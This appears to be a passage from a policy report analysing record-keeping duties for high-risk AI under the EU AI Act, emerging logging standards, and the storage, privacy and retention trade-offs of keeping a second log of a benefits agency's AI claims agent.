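Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. It does not specify who should write the log or require a second log for comparison. Several other articles affect what records are kept.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) and (2) | The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | The system can log events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring |
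| Article 12(3) | Providers of remote biometric identification systems | The log includes the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result |
| Article 14 | The provider, through the system's design | People can oversee the system, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
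| Article 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

Within Article 12, only paragraph 3 expressly requires the log to identify a person, and it covers only systems that recognise people at a distance, for example from their faces. Article 14 normally requires two people to verify a match from such a system separately before anyone acts on it, so it makes sense for the log to name them.

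The list in Article 12(3) applies only to certain biometric systems, but readers often take it for a general rule. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents the list as the minimum for high-risk systems without mentioning biometrics. An agency that makes the same mistake might assume that the law already requires its supplier to record which officer reviewed a claim. The general duty in Article 12(2) could require that in some cases, if the officer's identity is relevant to a risk or to monitoring, but it does not mention officers, their authority or their reasons.

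The conference paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because they don't record delegation or whether anyone exercised oversight. The paper is convincing about what an investigator needs, but it is less clear that Article 12 requires these details to be logged, because the article specifies so little.

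None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

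According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III also covers AI that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits. If our agency were in the EU and already used such a system, it might have until then to comply, but a major redesign would end the exemption sooner. An agent that only sends reminders is probably not high-risk.

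### Two unfinished standards

Companies will look to technical standards for the details that Article 12 omits. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes its scope as the capabilities, requirements and information model for logging events. It has been at the final vote, stage 50.20, since 28 August 2026, according to the ISO record that Zhao cites from September.

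The European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and by 29 September its status was "Under Approval". It may skip the usual formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), standards for the AI Act can do this if the consultation response is positive, and any comments are then held for the next version. Companies would get guidance sooner, but it might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

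The May draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Security specialists have used that definition for years, but it can lead to the confusion shown in the email case. If a supplier presented an intact hash chain as proof of integrity, a customer who knew the definition could believe that nothing was missing. The draft's treatment of events is more helpful. It counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a log could record that an approval never arrived.

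The draft follows the Act on naming people and puts "natural persons involved in review" in its section on remote biometric identification. A separate draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight.

### What a second log costs

The computing overhead is small. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The outside log in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. In practice it used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the log kept every version.

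The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. A log of everything that passes between claims-agent-7 and its model would contain discharge letters, claimants' explanations and everything officer 4417 typed, including remarks made at the end of a bad day. It would store medical details in a second place, where technical staff who never handle claims might read them. A supervisor could also use the log to time every officer, and some staff would avoid the agent as a result, just as some Norwegian hospital workers avoided records because of the access log.

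Most checks don't need the text. Testing the email claim requires the gateway to store only the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule uses, with limits on access and retention.

A hash can reveal the data it was made from. A six-digit claim number, for example, has only a million possible values, so anyone with a computer can hash them all and find the match. The agency should add a long random value to the data before hashing it and store that value separately.

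Storing only a letter's hash in the chain also lets the agency delete the letter later. Data protection law forbids the agency from keeping personal data longer than necessary, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The agency can instead delete the letter and its random value, so that nobody can read what the letter said and the remaining codes still verify.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many disputes. The mother in *KA* waited two years after her phone call for a full explanation of the refusal. Where harm is irreversible, the European draft would have logs kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical device that could mean decades, and a company would struggle to justify keeping every patient's data that long for a few unknown cases.

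For the late claims, the agency could set different periods according to what each record is for.

| Record | Who can read it | How long the agency keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record with reasons | Claims staff, the claimant, auditors | Until nobody can appeal, and through any appeal |
| Grants and delivery entries, with hashes | Auditors | The same |
| Full text of the agent's messages | Investigators, with a recorded reason | Six months, or longer for a disputed claim |
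| Officers' activity in the agent's interface | Investigators, never for performance reviews | Six months |

Before deleting the messages, the agency should compare the agent's log with the mail system's and look into any differences. Once the text is gone, it may be unable to explain a letter still in question.
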